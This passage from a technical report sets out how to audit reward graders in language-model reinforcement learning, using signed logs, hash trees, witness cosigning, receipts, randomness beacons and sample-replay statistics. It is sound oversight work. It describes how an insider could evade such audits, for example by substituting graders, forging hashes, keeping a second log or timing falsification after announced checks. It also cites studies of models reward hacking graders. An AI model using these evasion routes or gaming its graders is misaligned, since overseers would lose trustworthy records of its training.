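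When the declared grader cannot return a score, the run should stop rather than use a substitute. Some frameworks support this. According to its documentation, LightRFT, another open-source framework, tries a failed call up to five times with growing delays and then raises an error. VeRL-Omni can be set to stop training when a required scorer fails, but by default it records a score of 0 and continues.

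Retries make it practical to stop a run when a grading call fails. If each attempt failed independently 1% of the time, 99% of R1-Zero's steps would have a failure with only one attempt per call. With three attempts per call, the run would stop about five times in total. Real failures cluster, so a single server outage could make all three attempts fail. With VeRL-Omni's default settings, a server that never replied would hold up a batch for about six minutes before the run stopped, and the training hardware might then sit idle until someone fixed the server.

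Many retries would not delay training. Zhu and colleagues note that training cannot proceed until every score in the batch has come back, so only the last call to finish determines the delay. A program can repeat an earlier call while the model is still writing its longest answers. It can also send the call to another replica without changing the declared grader, provided that the replica has the same hash and settings. Retries do require spare hardware, sometimes a lot of it. Zhu and colleagues report that grading can cost about as much as training in the most processor-heavy tasks. Their system, which shares one grading service among several training runs and adjusts its size to the load, used up to 3.79 times fewer graphics processors for grading. A developer who reserved separate servers for an audited run would give up some of that saving.

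Discarding the episodes that a grader could not score is a compromise between stopping the run and inventing a score. If the program drops every group of 16 answers that contains a failure, it loses about 1.6% of its groups when 0.1% of calls fail, and about 15% when 1% fail. Dropping only the failed answers wastes less, but leaves each remaining answer with fewer others to be compared against. OpenRLHF already discards episodes for other reasons and can generate extra answers to replace them. Discarding still affects the model, because it learns nothing from the discarded episodes, so the log has to include them.

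Each grading server should record the hash of what it actually loaded, and the log should attach that hash to every call in place of the alias. The server needs to compute the hash only when it loads or changes a model. Hashing a judge with 72 billion parameters in 16-bit numbers, about 144 gigabytes, would take two or three minutes at one gigabyte per second. The record must also include any adapter, the number format and the prompt template. Logging these hashes exposes accidents such as a stale copy or a moved alias. It gives less protection against an insider who controls the server, who could make it report the declared hash whatever it had loaded.

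The last rule is to cap the number of failed calls and explain each one. If the run stops when it reaches the cap, the cap limits how many episodes a false outage could account for. A stricter cap would stop the run more often and make more work for engineers. Each kind of task also needs its own cap. If one subject made up 0.1% of the run, a single cap of 0.1% on the whole run would allow every call on that subject to fail.

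## What must each grader call record, and how is the record protected from later changes?

Engineers already log rewards to debug runs. Verma, for example, devotes a chapter to auditing rewards with JSONL files, which hold one record per line. An auditor also needs the entries to contain enough information to rerun any grader call, and needs any later change to them to be detectable, even one made by the people who run the training system.

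### One entry, field by field

The log needs one entry for every grader call, including calls that failed.

| Field | Contents | Claims it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Run and training step | The run's name and the step that will use the score | Completeness, use |
| Episode identifier | The task, the answer's place in its group, and which of the run's graders the call was for | Completeness |
| Input hash | Hash of the exact text or tokens that the grader read | Input |
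| Resolved grader hash | Hash of what the server had loaded: weights, adapter, prompt template, number format, code | Identity |
| Settings and random seed | Temperature, length limit, software version, seed | Computation |
| Score | The number the grader returned, before any clipping or rescaling, plus a hash of an AI judge's full reply | Computation, use |
| Attempt number | 1 for the first try, 2 for the first retry | Completeness |
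| Failure reason | Empty on success, otherwise a code such as "timeout" or "unreadable reply" | Computation, completeness |
| Time | When the service received the call and when it answered, for comparison with records of server faults and grader changes | Identity, completeness |
| Signature | The grading service's signature over all the other fields | None alone, but it exposes edits to the other fields |

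The grading service should compute the input hash after it has filled in the prompt template and cut the text to length. If the training program hashed a long answer before the service cut it short, an auditor would wrongly conclude that the grader had received the whole answer.

Replay needs the inputs themselves, so the developer must store them too. The developer can keep them in ordinary storage outside the log, because the hash in the log entry exposes any later change. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking training done by an outside provider, treats model weights and training data the same way.

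Each record should include the AI judge's seed, and a fixed rule should determine that seed, because someone free to choose it could try several and keep the score they liked. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a similar problem in a training run that used computers contributed by outsiders, who could have picked easy tasks for themselves. The developers computed the seed for each contributor's tasks from the contributor's address, the training step and the number of submissions so far, then reproduced the selection to check it. A judge's seed could likewise be computed from the run, step and episode identifier. If the formula leaves out the attempt number, a retry uses the same seed, so retrying gains little.

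The log needs a separate code for each kind of failure. *Reward Engine* (2026), a system that builds graders for AI agents, distinguishes among answers that break a requirement, cases with too little evidence to judge, and crashes in the checking program. If a log records all three as 0, an auditor cannot tell whether a 0 came from a bad answer or a broken grader.

The first entry should hold the developer's declaration, so that nobody can rewrite the rules after seeing the scores. It should also identify the training code. The records kept for *FSPO* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for language models, include the source code version, a hash of the configuration and a "dirty flag", which marks code with edits not saved to the version history. Each authorised change of grader during the run then gets its own entry.

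Two programs must turn the same entry into the same bytes, or their hashes will differ. *Audited Skill-Graph Self-Improvement for Agentic LLMs* (Huang and Huang, 2025) therefore proposes a fixed order of fields for a similar record of rewards. In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, Liu (2026) logged some small training runs and found that two runs with identical updates could have different hashes, because the hash included a label that had no effect on training. Liu's remedy was to hash only the fields that affect training. A grading log could use two hashes per entry. One would cover every field and expose any edit. The other would cover only the input, grader, settings and seed, so an auditor could find pairs of calls that should have received the same score.

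An entry like this takes up about 1 KB, so 10 million calls take up about 10 GB. If each stored input is 40 KB, or roughly 10,000 tokens of English, the inputs for those calls would take up 400 GB.

### A hash tree over four scores

A hash tree reduces the whole log to one hash, called the root, and still lets an auditor check a single entry. A program hashes each entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating these last two steps until only the root is left.

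SHA-256 is too long to work by hand, so this example uses a toy hash function that takes two numbers x and y, computes 3x + 7y + 11, and keeps the last two digits. The four answers in Verma's maths example had scores of 1, 0, 0 and 1. Hashing each entry's number with its score gives 21, 17, 20 and 30. The pair 21 and 17 then hashes to 93, the pair 20 and 30 hashes to 81, and those two results hash to 57, which is the root.

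```
                57
              /    \
           93        81
          /  \      /  \
        21    17  20    30
score    1     0   0     1
```

If someone later changes the second score from 0 to 1, its hash becomes 24, the hash above it becomes 42, and the root becomes 4. Anyone who wrote down the original root, 57, can see that the log has changed.

To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the developer gives the auditor that entry and two hashes, 21 and 81. The auditor hashes the entry to get 17, combines 21 with 17 to get 93, and combines 93 with 81 to get 57, which matches the root. This is an inclusion proof, and the auditor can check it without seeing the other three entries. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of 10 million entries contains about 24 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 768 bytes.

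The same tree can show that a log is append-only, meaning people can add entries but cannot change or remove old ones. Suppose two more answers arrive with scores of 1 and 0. Their entries hash to 33 and 29, and that pair hashes to 13. Combining the old root, 57, with 13 gives a new root of 73. An auditor who kept the old root needs only the number 13, called a consistency proof, to confirm that the longer log still begins with the same four entries. Under the rules in Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a consistency proof for a log of 10 million entries never needs more than 25 hashes, or 800 bytes.

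Unlike SHA-256, the toy function would let anyone find other scores that also give 57. The real design also adds one byte to the start of each entry and a different byte to the start of each pair of hashes before hashing them, so that nobody can pass off a pair as an entry.

### Lodging the root outside the developer

A hash tree gives an outsider no protection while the developer holds the only copy of the root. Someone who changes a score can instantly recompute the two dozen hashes above it, and the altered log will match its new root. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for logging what AI agents do, criticises Amazon's CloudTrail service on these grounds. CloudTrail publishes hashes of its customers' logs, but customers have to trust Amazon to run the service honestly, so the hashes don't help them in a dispute with Amazon. The same problem arises in an audit of a training run,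 because the developer is always a party to the dispute.

The developer also has to lodge roots during the run, because if it lodged only one at the end, it could have written the entire log shortly beforehand. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), a draft for an internet standard, requires the operator to declare the longest interval between roots, so that a missing root is noticeable. Someone can still write a false time into an entry, but cannot insert the entry into a part of the log that a lodged root already covers. An entry can therefore be backdated by at most the declared interval plus any delay in lodging. Lodging a root at every training step looks practical. The hashes for R1-Zero's 10,400 steps would total about 333 KB, and each new root would cover 512 more answers.

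Once a root is lodged, the auditor can choose which entries to check, and it is too late for the developer to prepare them. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) uses this order to verify the training of small neural networks. The trainer lodges one root for each pass through the training data, and the verifier then uses newly generated random numbers to select segments to rerun. The trainer can delete the other segments, which cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17. A developer could discard most of its stored grader inputs in the same way, but an auditor who later became suspicious of one subject would have little left to replay.

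### Certificate Transparency and the need for witnesses

Certificate Transparency is the working precedent for such a log. It protects the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. A browser trusts a certificate because an organisation called a certification authority has signed it, but an authority may sign a certificate for the wrong party by mistake or because an attacker has broken into it. Authorities therefore submit their certificates to public logs built on hash trees, and each log returns a signed timestamp. Browsers can reject certificates that lack a timestamp, and domain owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested. If a log issues a timestamp and then leaves the certificate out, anyone who has seen the timestamp can demand an inclusion proof, and failure to supply one is evidence against the log's operator.

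Certificate logs show that append-only logs can work at the scale of the internet, but they are public, and every domain has an owner with a reason to check them. A grading log would be private, and even an outsider who could read it would not recognise a wrong score on sight, so an auditor would have to recompute scores to find false entries.

Laurie and colleagues note that a dishonest operator of a Certificate Transparency log can show different versions of it to different people, and they leave the remedy to others. In a training run, a developer could give one root to an auditor and another to a regulator, and each would see a consistent history. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for keeping evidence of what AI agents did, uses a remedy from Syta and colleagues, in which independent witnesses sign each root before anyone relies on it.

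A witness is an organisation that keeps the last root it accepted from a log. The developer sends it each new root with a consistency proof, and the witness signs only if the proof shows that the new log extends the old one. Under Mih's draft, a witness that finds a mismatch must refuse to sign and treat the mismatch as evidence that someone altered the log, never as an error to retry. The witness sees no entries, so the developer does not have to show it any prompts, answers or scores.

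One witness is not enough to rule out a second version of the log. A contributor to the mailing list of Sigsum, a transparency log project, explained in 2022 that a witness's signature means only that nobody has shown that witness a conflicting version. *tlog cosignature*, a specification for these signatures, describes requiring a quorum of witnesses as the defence. If a run has five witnesses and auditors accept a root only when four have signed it, two conflicting roots would need eight signatures in total. At least three witnesses would have to sign both, which an honest witness never does. If three signatures were enough, a single dishonest witness could make both versions acceptable.

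Every signed root includes the number of entries, so it shows witnesses roughly how large the run is. The developer can hide the size by adding dummy entries. A harder problem is that the developer might keep a second log under another name, which no witness would connect with the first. Before the run starts, the declaration therefore has to specify the log, its witnesses and the interval between signed roots.

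### Receipts and missing numbers

Witnesses protect only the entries that reach the log. To find calls that never reached it, an auditor needs two records made by different systems.

The training program numbers each call before any router decides where the call goes, and it records that number with a hash of the input it sent. The grading service scores the answer and signs a receipt containing the call number, the input hash, the grader hash and the score. The signed receipt becomes the log entry. The training program rejects any score that arrives without a receipt. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), an internet standard for signed statements about products such as software, applies a similar rule. Because a company can register some statements and withhold others, it advises users to reject any statement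 without proof that a trusted log has registered it.

The auditor then compares the two records:

| Training program's record | Grading service's receipts | What needs explaining |
|---|---|---|
| A call and a score | No receipt | Something else may have supplied the score |
| No such call | A receipt | The program may have discarded an attempt |
| A score of 0 | A receipt for a score of 1 | Something changed the score after grading |
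| A hash of one text | A receipt for another text | Something changed the input on the way, perhaps a declared template or length limit |

Gaps in the numbering show where calls are missing. If a second group of machines scored 2% of the episodes and logged nothing, about 10 of the 512 call numbers in each of R1-Zero's steps would have no receipt. The grading service should number its receipts too, so that nobody can remove one without leaving a gap. Each replica can keep its own sequence, so that hundreds of servers don't have to coordinate.

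Unlogged calls leave a gap in the numbering only if the program numbers each grader call before it has any information about which calls will go unlogged. Otherwise, it can leave those calls unnumbered. The auditor can also compare the total number of calls with the declared size of the run. For a run of R1-Zero's size, the total should be 5,324,800, and any shortfall needs an explanation. An insider could also score extra answers outside the declared batches, which a count of the logged episodes would miss. To rule that out, an auditor has to tie the log to the weight updates.

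Matching records prove little if one administrator has access to the training program, the grading service and its signing key, because that person could make the records agree. Huang and Huang recommend separating duties between the system that runs the model and the system that verifies its work. For grading, different teams should run the training program and the grading service, and dedicated hardware can hold the signing key so that an administrator cannot copy it. An executive in charge of both teams could still order them to make the records agree.

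### An intact log can be a false one

A grading service that has loaded a substitute grader could still write the declared grader's hash into every entry. Every inclusion proof would be valid, and the witnesses would sign every root. Mih warns that witnesses do not establish whether an entry is true, and Birkholz and colleagues say that registering a statement proves only who issued it. Lodging the roots forces an insider to commit to a false entry before knowing whether an auditor will replay it, but this is useful only if someone does replay entries. When Nguyen and colleagues tested fabricated training runs that reused genuine statistics, none of their statistical detectors could tell the fabricated runs from honest ones, and only rerunning parts of the training exposed them.

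Liu's study, dated September 2026, combined a log with exact replay of rewards in two small control tasks. In CartPole a network learns to balance a pole on a moving cart, and in Acrobot it learns to swing up a two-jointed arm. Liu trained networks from eight random starting points on each task and recorded about 4.3 million steps, as well as every weight update. The records formed a hash chain, a simpler structure than a tree:

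h_t = H(h_{t−1} ‖ payload_t)

Here payload_t is the record at position t, h_{t−1} is the hash for the previous position, ‖ means concatenation, and H is SHA-256. Changing one record changes every hash after it. To check a single entry, an auditor has to recompute all the hashes from that entry to the next hash they trust, whereas a tree gives a short proof.

After training, Liu replayed the recorded actions in the simulators with the original random seeds. In 2,864,973 checks, every replayed step matched the log exactly, including its reward. Liu also changed the first reward in a copy of a 100,000-decision CartPole log, and the checking program rejected the copy at step 1. This edit was easy to detect because Liu deliberately left the hashes unchanged. If someone had recomputed the hash chain after the edit, the auditor would have needed the replay or an outside copy of a hash to detect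 it.

The conditions were also unusually favourable for replay. A simulator computes its reward by a fixed rule, so it is reasonable to demand an exact match, and Liu did not test whether the rewards still match on different hardware. Even under these conditions, Liu writes that replay "cannot establish that the recorder was honest". The matching rewards show what the simulator gives for the recorded actions. Liu's replay did not recompute the weight updates, so a dishonest trainer could have trained a network on altered rewards, logged the simulator's real ones, and passed both the hash check and the replay.

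## How many scores must an auditor check, and how should they be chosen?

Replay can expose a false log entry, but replaying a whole run could take as much compute as the original grading. Replaying a random sample takes far less. If replaying a substituted call always exposes it, about 30,000 replays give a 95% chance of catching a substitute grader that answered 1 call in 10,000. In a run the size of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, that is about 0.6% of the calls. Sampling works only if nobody can learn which calls will be chosen until the log can no longer be changed.

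### Commit first, draw afterwards

The audit has four steps:

1. The developer lodges the root of the hash tree with outside witnesses, which fixes every entry in the log.
2. A source that neither the developer nor the auditor controls then produces a random number, and a published program converts it into a list of entries.
3. The developer hands over the listed entries, their stored inputs and their inclusion proofs.
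4. The auditor runs the declared grader on those inputs and compares the new scores with the logged ones.

If the developer saw the list before submitting the root, an insider could have the declared grader score the listed answers and use a substitute's scores for the rest. All 30,000 replays would match, even if the substitute had scored 99% of the run.

A developer who cannot predict the draw may still be able to repeat it. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, give the example of an auditor who opens 100 records from a set of 1,000 that contains ten bad ones. A single draw misses all ten about 35% of the time. If the data holder can register five versions of the records, get a separate draw for each and publish only the most favourable one, the bad records go undetected 88% of the time.

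They propose that the parties agree in advance on a name for the audit. Several independent servers register commitments, and each server accepts only one commitment under that name. After the draw, the auditor checks directly with the servers what they registered, because a data holder who disliked the result could otherwise blame a faulty server and start again. For a training run, the declaration can specify the log, the witnesses and a single draw for each root. *SOBA* (2011), a design for election audits, likewise allows officials to select the random number only once.

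Karamuk and colleagues also count a chosen record as a failure if the data holder cannot produce it, even though files do get lost. If a substitute grader answered 0.01% of calls, a sample of 30,000 would contain only about three of its scores, so an auditor who excused three missing files might overlook all the evidence of the substitution.

The auditor can draw the sample once at the end or a little at a time during the run. Drawing during the run could reveal an outdated grader before it scores many more answers. But Nguyen and colleagues point out that if the auditor has announced a fixed number of checks, the trainer knows when the last one is done and can falsify the rest of the run without risk.

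A separate random choice for each entry avoids this problem. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues, 2018) proposes the same method for elections, where each ballot enters the sample with a set probability, independently of the others. If each call had a 0.56% chance of selection, an auditor would replay an average of about three of the 512 calls in each of R1-Zero's steps, including the last.

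### Public dice and randomness beacons

Election officials have used this order for years. In a risk-limiting audit, they examine randomly chosen paper ballots until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough or they have counted every ballot by hand. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) explains that to check individual ballots against the machine count, officials need the voting system to commit first to how it read each one. When counties rehearse their audits, the Colorado Secretary of State's *Election Rules* (2024) require them to hash and upload the list of ballots and the machine's record of the votes.

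Colorado waits until later to choose the seed, the random number that determines which ballots to examine. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Notice of Public Meeting to Establish the Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* (2025) set the meeting for the 13th day after the election. Staff rolled 20 ten-sided dice, one for each digit of the seed, according to the Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025). *Assessing the accuracy of the Australian Senate count* (2022) recommends that the electoral commission also commit in advance to the method of choosing the seed and to the program that turns it into a list of ballots. Observers can then rerun the program.

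An auditor can roll dice for a single draw at the end of a run, but drawing after each of R1-Zero's 10,400 steps would require something faster, such as a randomness beacon, a service that publishes a new random value on a fixed schedule. Karamuk and colleagues use a beacon called drand. A network of computers jointly runs drand and produces a new value every three seconds. Nobody can predict or choose the value unless they control at least a set number of those computers.

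In their protocol, the data holder signs a commitment and sends it to the servers, and the value the beacon publishes two rounds later determines the sample. A server must refuse a commitment that arrives too late for that round. Otherwise, small network delays could lead two servers to use different rounds, and therefore different samples, for the same commitment. In a test with three servers and 630 commitments, many of them deliberately delayed, all 807 registrations the servers accepted used the correct round. The witnesses of a grading log could do the servers' job if they also recorded when each root arrived.

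*OVIG* combines the beacon's value with the commitments themselves. Adapted to a grading log, its formula would be:

seed = H(run name ‖ root ‖ beacon value)

Here H is a hash function and ‖ means concatenation, as before. Anyone with the root and the beacon's public record can recompute the seed and check that the auditor opened the right entries.

Ottoboni and colleagues estimate that a sample of 1% of ballots would have had at least a 99% chance of confirming the 2016 US presidential result in 42 states. So few ballots are enough because reversing a result usually takes many wrong ones, and officials can estimate roughly how many from the reported margin. But nobody has measured the equivalent for a training run, which is the smallest substitution rate that would change the model. The auditor therefore has to choose a rate to test for and state it alongside the result.

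Both kinds of audit also need a reliable count of the items to be audited. *New Algorithms and Applications for Risk-Limiting Audits* (2023) warns that if officials don't know how many ballots exist, the audit may leave some out. Officials check the total in a separate procedure called a compliance audit. In a training run, comparing numbered calls with the grading service's receipts serves the same purpose. Sampling from the log cannot replace this comparison.

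### How many calls to replay

Let f be the substitution rate and d the chance that one replay exposes a substituted score. The value of d depends mostly on how precisely the auditor can reproduce the original score. A randomly chosen call is a substituted one with probability f, and the replay then exposes it with probability d. One replay therefore finds a substitution with probability f × d and fails to find one with probability 1 − f × d. The chance that n replays all fail is (1 − f × d)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

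P = 1 − (1 − f × d)^n

For 95% confidence, n is roughly 3 divided by f × d.

The formula supports Redwood Research's view that checking 100 random samples would probably have caught the fault that affected 8% of Anthropic's training episodes. If the reader always recognises the fault, the chance of catching it is 99.98%, compared with about 1% for a fault in 0.01% of episodes.

| Substitution rate (f) | Substituted calls in a run of R1-Zero's size | Replays for 95% confidence if d = 1 | If d = 0.1 | If d = 0.01 |
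|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 532,000 | 29 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1% | 53,000 | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 5,300 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| 0.01% | 530 | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3 million |

Nguyen and colleagues tested a version of this formula on small neural networks. They fabricated 10% of a training run and re-executed ten randomly chosen segments. If every fabricated segment failed the check, at most about 35% of such runs should have passed. The actual share was between 31% and 49%, depending on the type of network. Almost all the excess was due to chance in which segments were drawn. In one case, however, the verifier picked a partly fabricated segment and it passed because the tolerance for numerical noise was too loose, so d was 0 for that segment.

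The number of replays needed depends on the substitution rate and hardly at all on the size of the run. This favours large developers if the danger lies in a fixed share of calls, but if it lies in a fixed number, the number of replays needed grows with the run. Suppose 250 altered calls were enough to do harm, as 250 documents were in Souly and colleagues' poisoning study. The auditor would need about 64,000 replays in a run of R1-Zero's size and about 640,000 in one ten times as large. If only one call had been altered, the auditor would have to replay 95% of the log to have a 95% chance of finding it.

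If 30,000 replays all match and d is 1, a substitution rate of 0.01% or more would have produced a mismatch at least 95% of the time. This does not prove that the rate was zero, or mean that there is a 95% chance that the run was honest.

False alarms also matter more in a large sample. If an honest replay fails to match once in 100,000 times, 30,000 replays of an honest run will produce at least one mismatch about 26% of the time. An auditor who ignored up to three mismatches would need about 78,000 replays to keep the 95% chance of catching a rate of 0.01%. Investigating each mismatch usually takes less work. The auditor can rerun that call several times, then draw a second sample from the same server, subject and hour, using a fresh value from the beacon.

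### Substitutions concentrated in one subject

An insider with a purpose would probably alter calls on a particular subject. Suppose a domain, meaning one kind of task, holds 1% of a run's calls, and a substitute grader answers 1% of the calls in that domain. That is 0.01% of the run's calls, so an auditor sampling from the whole run needs about 30,000 replays. An auditor who knew which domain to check would need about 300. But if there are 100 domains of that size and the auditor doesn't know which to suspect, checking 300 calls from each again takes 30,000 replays.

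Dividing a run into domains and sampling each one separately helps when some domains are small. Suppose one sensitive subject accounts for only 530 of R1-Zero's calls, and a substitute grader scored 53 of them. A sample of 30,000 calls from the whole run would include about three on that subject and would have about a 26% chance of including any of the 53. If the auditor instead took at least 100 calls from every domain, the chance would be above 99.9%. This would add little work for one subject, but someone has to define the domains before the draw, and an altered set of calls may not match any of them.

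An auditor with some idea of where to look can rank the domains by risk. Suppose the auditor can run 3,000 replays and uses them all on the ten most suspicious of the 100 equal-sized domains, 300 in each. If the altered calls are in one of those ten, the auditor has a 95% chance of finding them, and otherwise no chance. With a ranking no better than guesswork, the overall chance is about 9.5%. Spreading the replays evenly across all 100 domains would give about 26%. The ranking is therefore worth using only if the ten domains have a better than 27% chance of including the one with the altered calls.

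The auditor should keep the ranking secret until the developer has lodged the root, because a published ranking would show an insider where checks were rare. The auditor can publish a hash of the ranking beforehand to prove later that the ranking did not change after the draw. A single draw at the end of the run makes the ranking easier to keep secret, because draws during the run would gradually reveal which domains the auditor distrusted. The developer would then have to keep all the grader inputs, but at 40 KB each, R1-Zero's would take up only about 213 GB.

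*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a comparable routine in a real reinforcement learning run with 147 training environments. Every one to three days, the team ran automatic checks on 10,000 to 100,000 sessions. For the three highest-scoring sessions in each environment, they also reconstructed the work that the grader had scored and examined what that work did. That comes to 441 close inspections per round, so frequent checks of this kind are practical. The team was looking for cheating by the model, which tends to produce high scores. An auditor who inspected only the highest-scoring sessions, however, would miss a substitute grader that marked good answers down.

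### Giving influential calls more weight

Some scores change the model much more than others. Under DeepSeek's formula, if one of 16 answers passes, that answer gets an advantage of +3.87. If eight pass, each of them gets +1, and if 15 pass, each gets +0.26. A wrongly awarded pass therefore does the most damage when few other answers in the group passed.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, used this fact to decide where to apply a limited number of checks. They trained models with a grader that could be fooled, and used a stricter, more resource-intensive one to find and penalise some of the cheats. When they checked the groups with the fewest passes first, cheating on programming tasks fell almost to zero within about ten steps. When they checked groups in random order, 36–52% of answers were still cheats late in training, and the procedure used about twice as many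 checks.

That experiment was about discouraging cheating, whereas an auditor only wants to detect substitutions, but the same reasoning can guide the sample. Suppose the auditor selects each call with a probability proportional to the size of its advantage, ignoring the sign. The detection formula still works if f is replaced by f_w, the altered calls' share of all the advantage in the run:

f_w = (sum of |A_i| over altered calls) / (sum of |A_i| over all calls)

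If altered calls make up 0.01% of the run but have four times the average advantage, f_w is 0.04%. About 7,500 replays are then enough, instead of 30,000.

The auditor should choose part of the sample without regard to advantage. If every answer in a group received the same score, their advantages are all zero, so sampling by advantage would never select that group. But a substitute grader may have caused the tie by giving equal scores to answers that the declared grader would have scored differently.

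Redwood Research suggests concentrating some checks on especially influential parts of training, such as the end. Suppose an auditor with 30,000 replays spends half on the last tenth of a run and half on the rest. If 0.01% of the run's calls were altered, all in the last tenth, the auditor would almost certainly find at least one. If they were all earlier, the chance would be about 81%, compared with 95% if the replays were spread evenly over the run. Redwood does not estimate how much more the late steps matter, so the auditor must judge how to divide the replays.

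To detect altered scores, it is better to sample single calls than whole groups of 16, and to replay the rest of a group only after finding a mismatch. Replaying whole groups is never more efficient per call and can be much worse. If the altered calls are scattered, with one per group, 30,000 replays work about equally well either way. But if a substitute scored all 16 answers in each group it touched and d is 1, the other 15 replays in a group add nothing to the first, so an auditor replaying whole groups would need about 30,000 groups, or 480,000 replays. Li and colleagues checked whole groups because their penalty was meant to reverse the training signal for the entire group. An auditor who samples single calls can still read all 16 logged scores in each call's group and check the advantage calculation, which takes almost no computing time.

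### Audits designed for profit-seeking cheats

*INTELLECT-2*, the run that used outsiders' computers, shows random checks working while training a 32-billion-parameter model. With each answer, a contributor's computer sent a compact fingerprint of the model's internal state, taken every 32 tokens. Prime Intellect's validators recomputed the fingerprints for random subsets of the submissions. This was up to 100 times faster than generating the answers, because a validator could process the finished text all at once. Checks typically took less than a minute. If a file failed, the system rejected it, penalised the computer that sent it and removed that computer from the pool.

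These checks covered the answers but left the grading largely unverified. A validator could tell whether the right model had written an answer and whether it had ended properly. For rewards, *INTELLECT-2* reports only a check that each number fell within set bounds. The contributors' computers also ran the model's programs against the unit tests, so a false report that a program had passed would have satisfied the bounds check. Rerunning the tests on the same random submissions would have shown whether their reported results were correct.

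*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies random checks to commercial AI services. The auditor poses as an ordinary customer and sends random queries. The service returns each reply with a commitment to the intermediate numbers it computed. The auditor then reveals who they are and demands proof that the promised model produced the reply. As in the audit of a grading log, the service commits before it knows which replies the auditor will check. Producing a proof takes 400 to 900 times as long as answering the query, but very few queries need one. Keeping the necessary records slows the service by about 1% at most.

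The paper's main example assumes that the service cheats on a fraction f = 10% of queries and that each check of a dishonest reply has a d = 1% chance of exposing it. Each checked query then has an f × d = 0.001 chance of exposing the cheating, so checking about 3,000 queries gives 95% confidence of exposing it at least once. In the paper's tests, a single check exposed a smaller substitute model more than 40% of the time, but exposed the right model run at reduced precision as little as 1.3% of the time.

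The 10% minimum assumes that a service cheats to save money, and a company that used a cheaper model for one query in 10,000 would save almost nothing. Guo and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who would accept higher costs to serve a different model. An insider who wants to change what a model learns may be that kind of attacker. Running a second grader costs extra, and the insider gains nothing by using it on more calls than they need, so the 10% minimum doesn't apply.

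Penalties don't restore it. *OVIG* requires an outside training provider to put down a deposit and calculates how large the penalty for a failed audit must be to make cheating unprofitable:

L > (C + (1 − p) × V) / (p − η) − R

Here L is the penalty, C is the training cost that the provider saves by cheating, and V is any further private gain from successful cheating. The chance that the audit catches the cheating is p, the chance that it wrongly rejects honest work is η, and R is the payment for the job. Suppose V is $10 million, η is 0.5%, and C and R are small enough to ignore. A penalty of about $530,000 is then enough if p is 95%, but it has to be about $2 billion if p is 1%.

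An insider's gain, V, could be control over a model that millions of people use, which has no obvious price. The company would probably pay the penalty while the insider kept the gain, and a foreign spy might not care about the company's losses. The audit therefore has to be likely to catch even a small substitution, and this depends heavily on d, the chance that replaying a substituted call exposes the substitution. If a substitute grader answered 0.01% of calls and d were 1%, as in Guo and colleagues' example, the auditor would need about 3 million replays, more than half of R1-Zero's run.

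## When a score is recomputed, how close must it be to the logged one?

The declared grader does not always return the same score twice for the same episode. An auditor who demands an exact match from an ordinary grading server will therefore reject some genuine scores, while one who accepts small differences will also pass a substitute grader whose scores fall within that margin. A developer can largely avoid this problem by running the grader in a deterministic mode, and by late 2026 the overhead of such modes was low enough to use them for a whole run. Otherwise, the auditor has to measure how much genuine scores vary and set a tolerance, the largest difference to treat as numerical noise.

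### Why the same grader gives different scores

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of a sum can change its total. The 16-bit format bf16, which many language models use, cannot represent 257. In bf16, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, because each 257 rounds down to 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. A language model computes many long sums, and the programs that do this on graphics processors, called kernels, split each sum into pieces and add the pieces in an order that depends on the workload.

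A server processes several requests together in a batch, and the batch size varies with the load. Willison (2025) quotes the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which concluded that this variation is the main reason model servers give inconsistent outputs. A score can therefore depend on how many other answers reached the grader at the same time.

Karvonen and colleagues list further causes, including the type of processor, the software version and how a large model is divided among processors. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks, add another cause. Each sub-network has limited capacity, so the route a token takes can depend on the other requests in the batch.

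An AI judge run at a temperature above zero also samples its words at random. Recording the random seed lets an auditor repeat the draws, but it does not remove the rounding differences.

### How large the differences are

Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab sent the same request to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model 1,000 times. The temperature was zero, so the model always chose its most likely token, yet it produced 80 different outputs.

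Changing the batch size changes few individual tokens. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared five models' outputs at several batch sizes with those of a deterministic reference. The two Llama models chose a different token at 0.32–0.59% of steps, and the highest rate for any model was 1.27%. But one changed token can alter everything the model writes after it. Llama-3.1-8B's rate on maths problems was 0.48% per token. At that rate, about 62% of 200-token replies would differ somewhere if the changes were independent. A judge that replies with a single mark would give a different mark far less often.

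The changes happen mostly where two tokens are nearly tied. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) reports running the same prompts 50 times on four kinds of processor. About 90% of the token probabilities tracked varied by less than 0.01%, while roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. The variation grew with batch size but hardly at all with model size. It was largest for mid-range probabilities and tiny near 0 or 1.

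A reward model's score may not have that stability, because it is a raw output of the last layer, like a logit, the number that a language model assigns to each token before converting it to a probability. Fu and colleagues found that logits varied by similar amounts whether or not the probability was extreme. Chu and colleagues measured the largest change among the top 50 logits, which was typically 0.25–0.51 for four of their models and 1.66 for the fifth. Those figures overstate the noise in a single output, and a reward head may use a different scale, so they are only a rough guide to the noise in a reward model's score.

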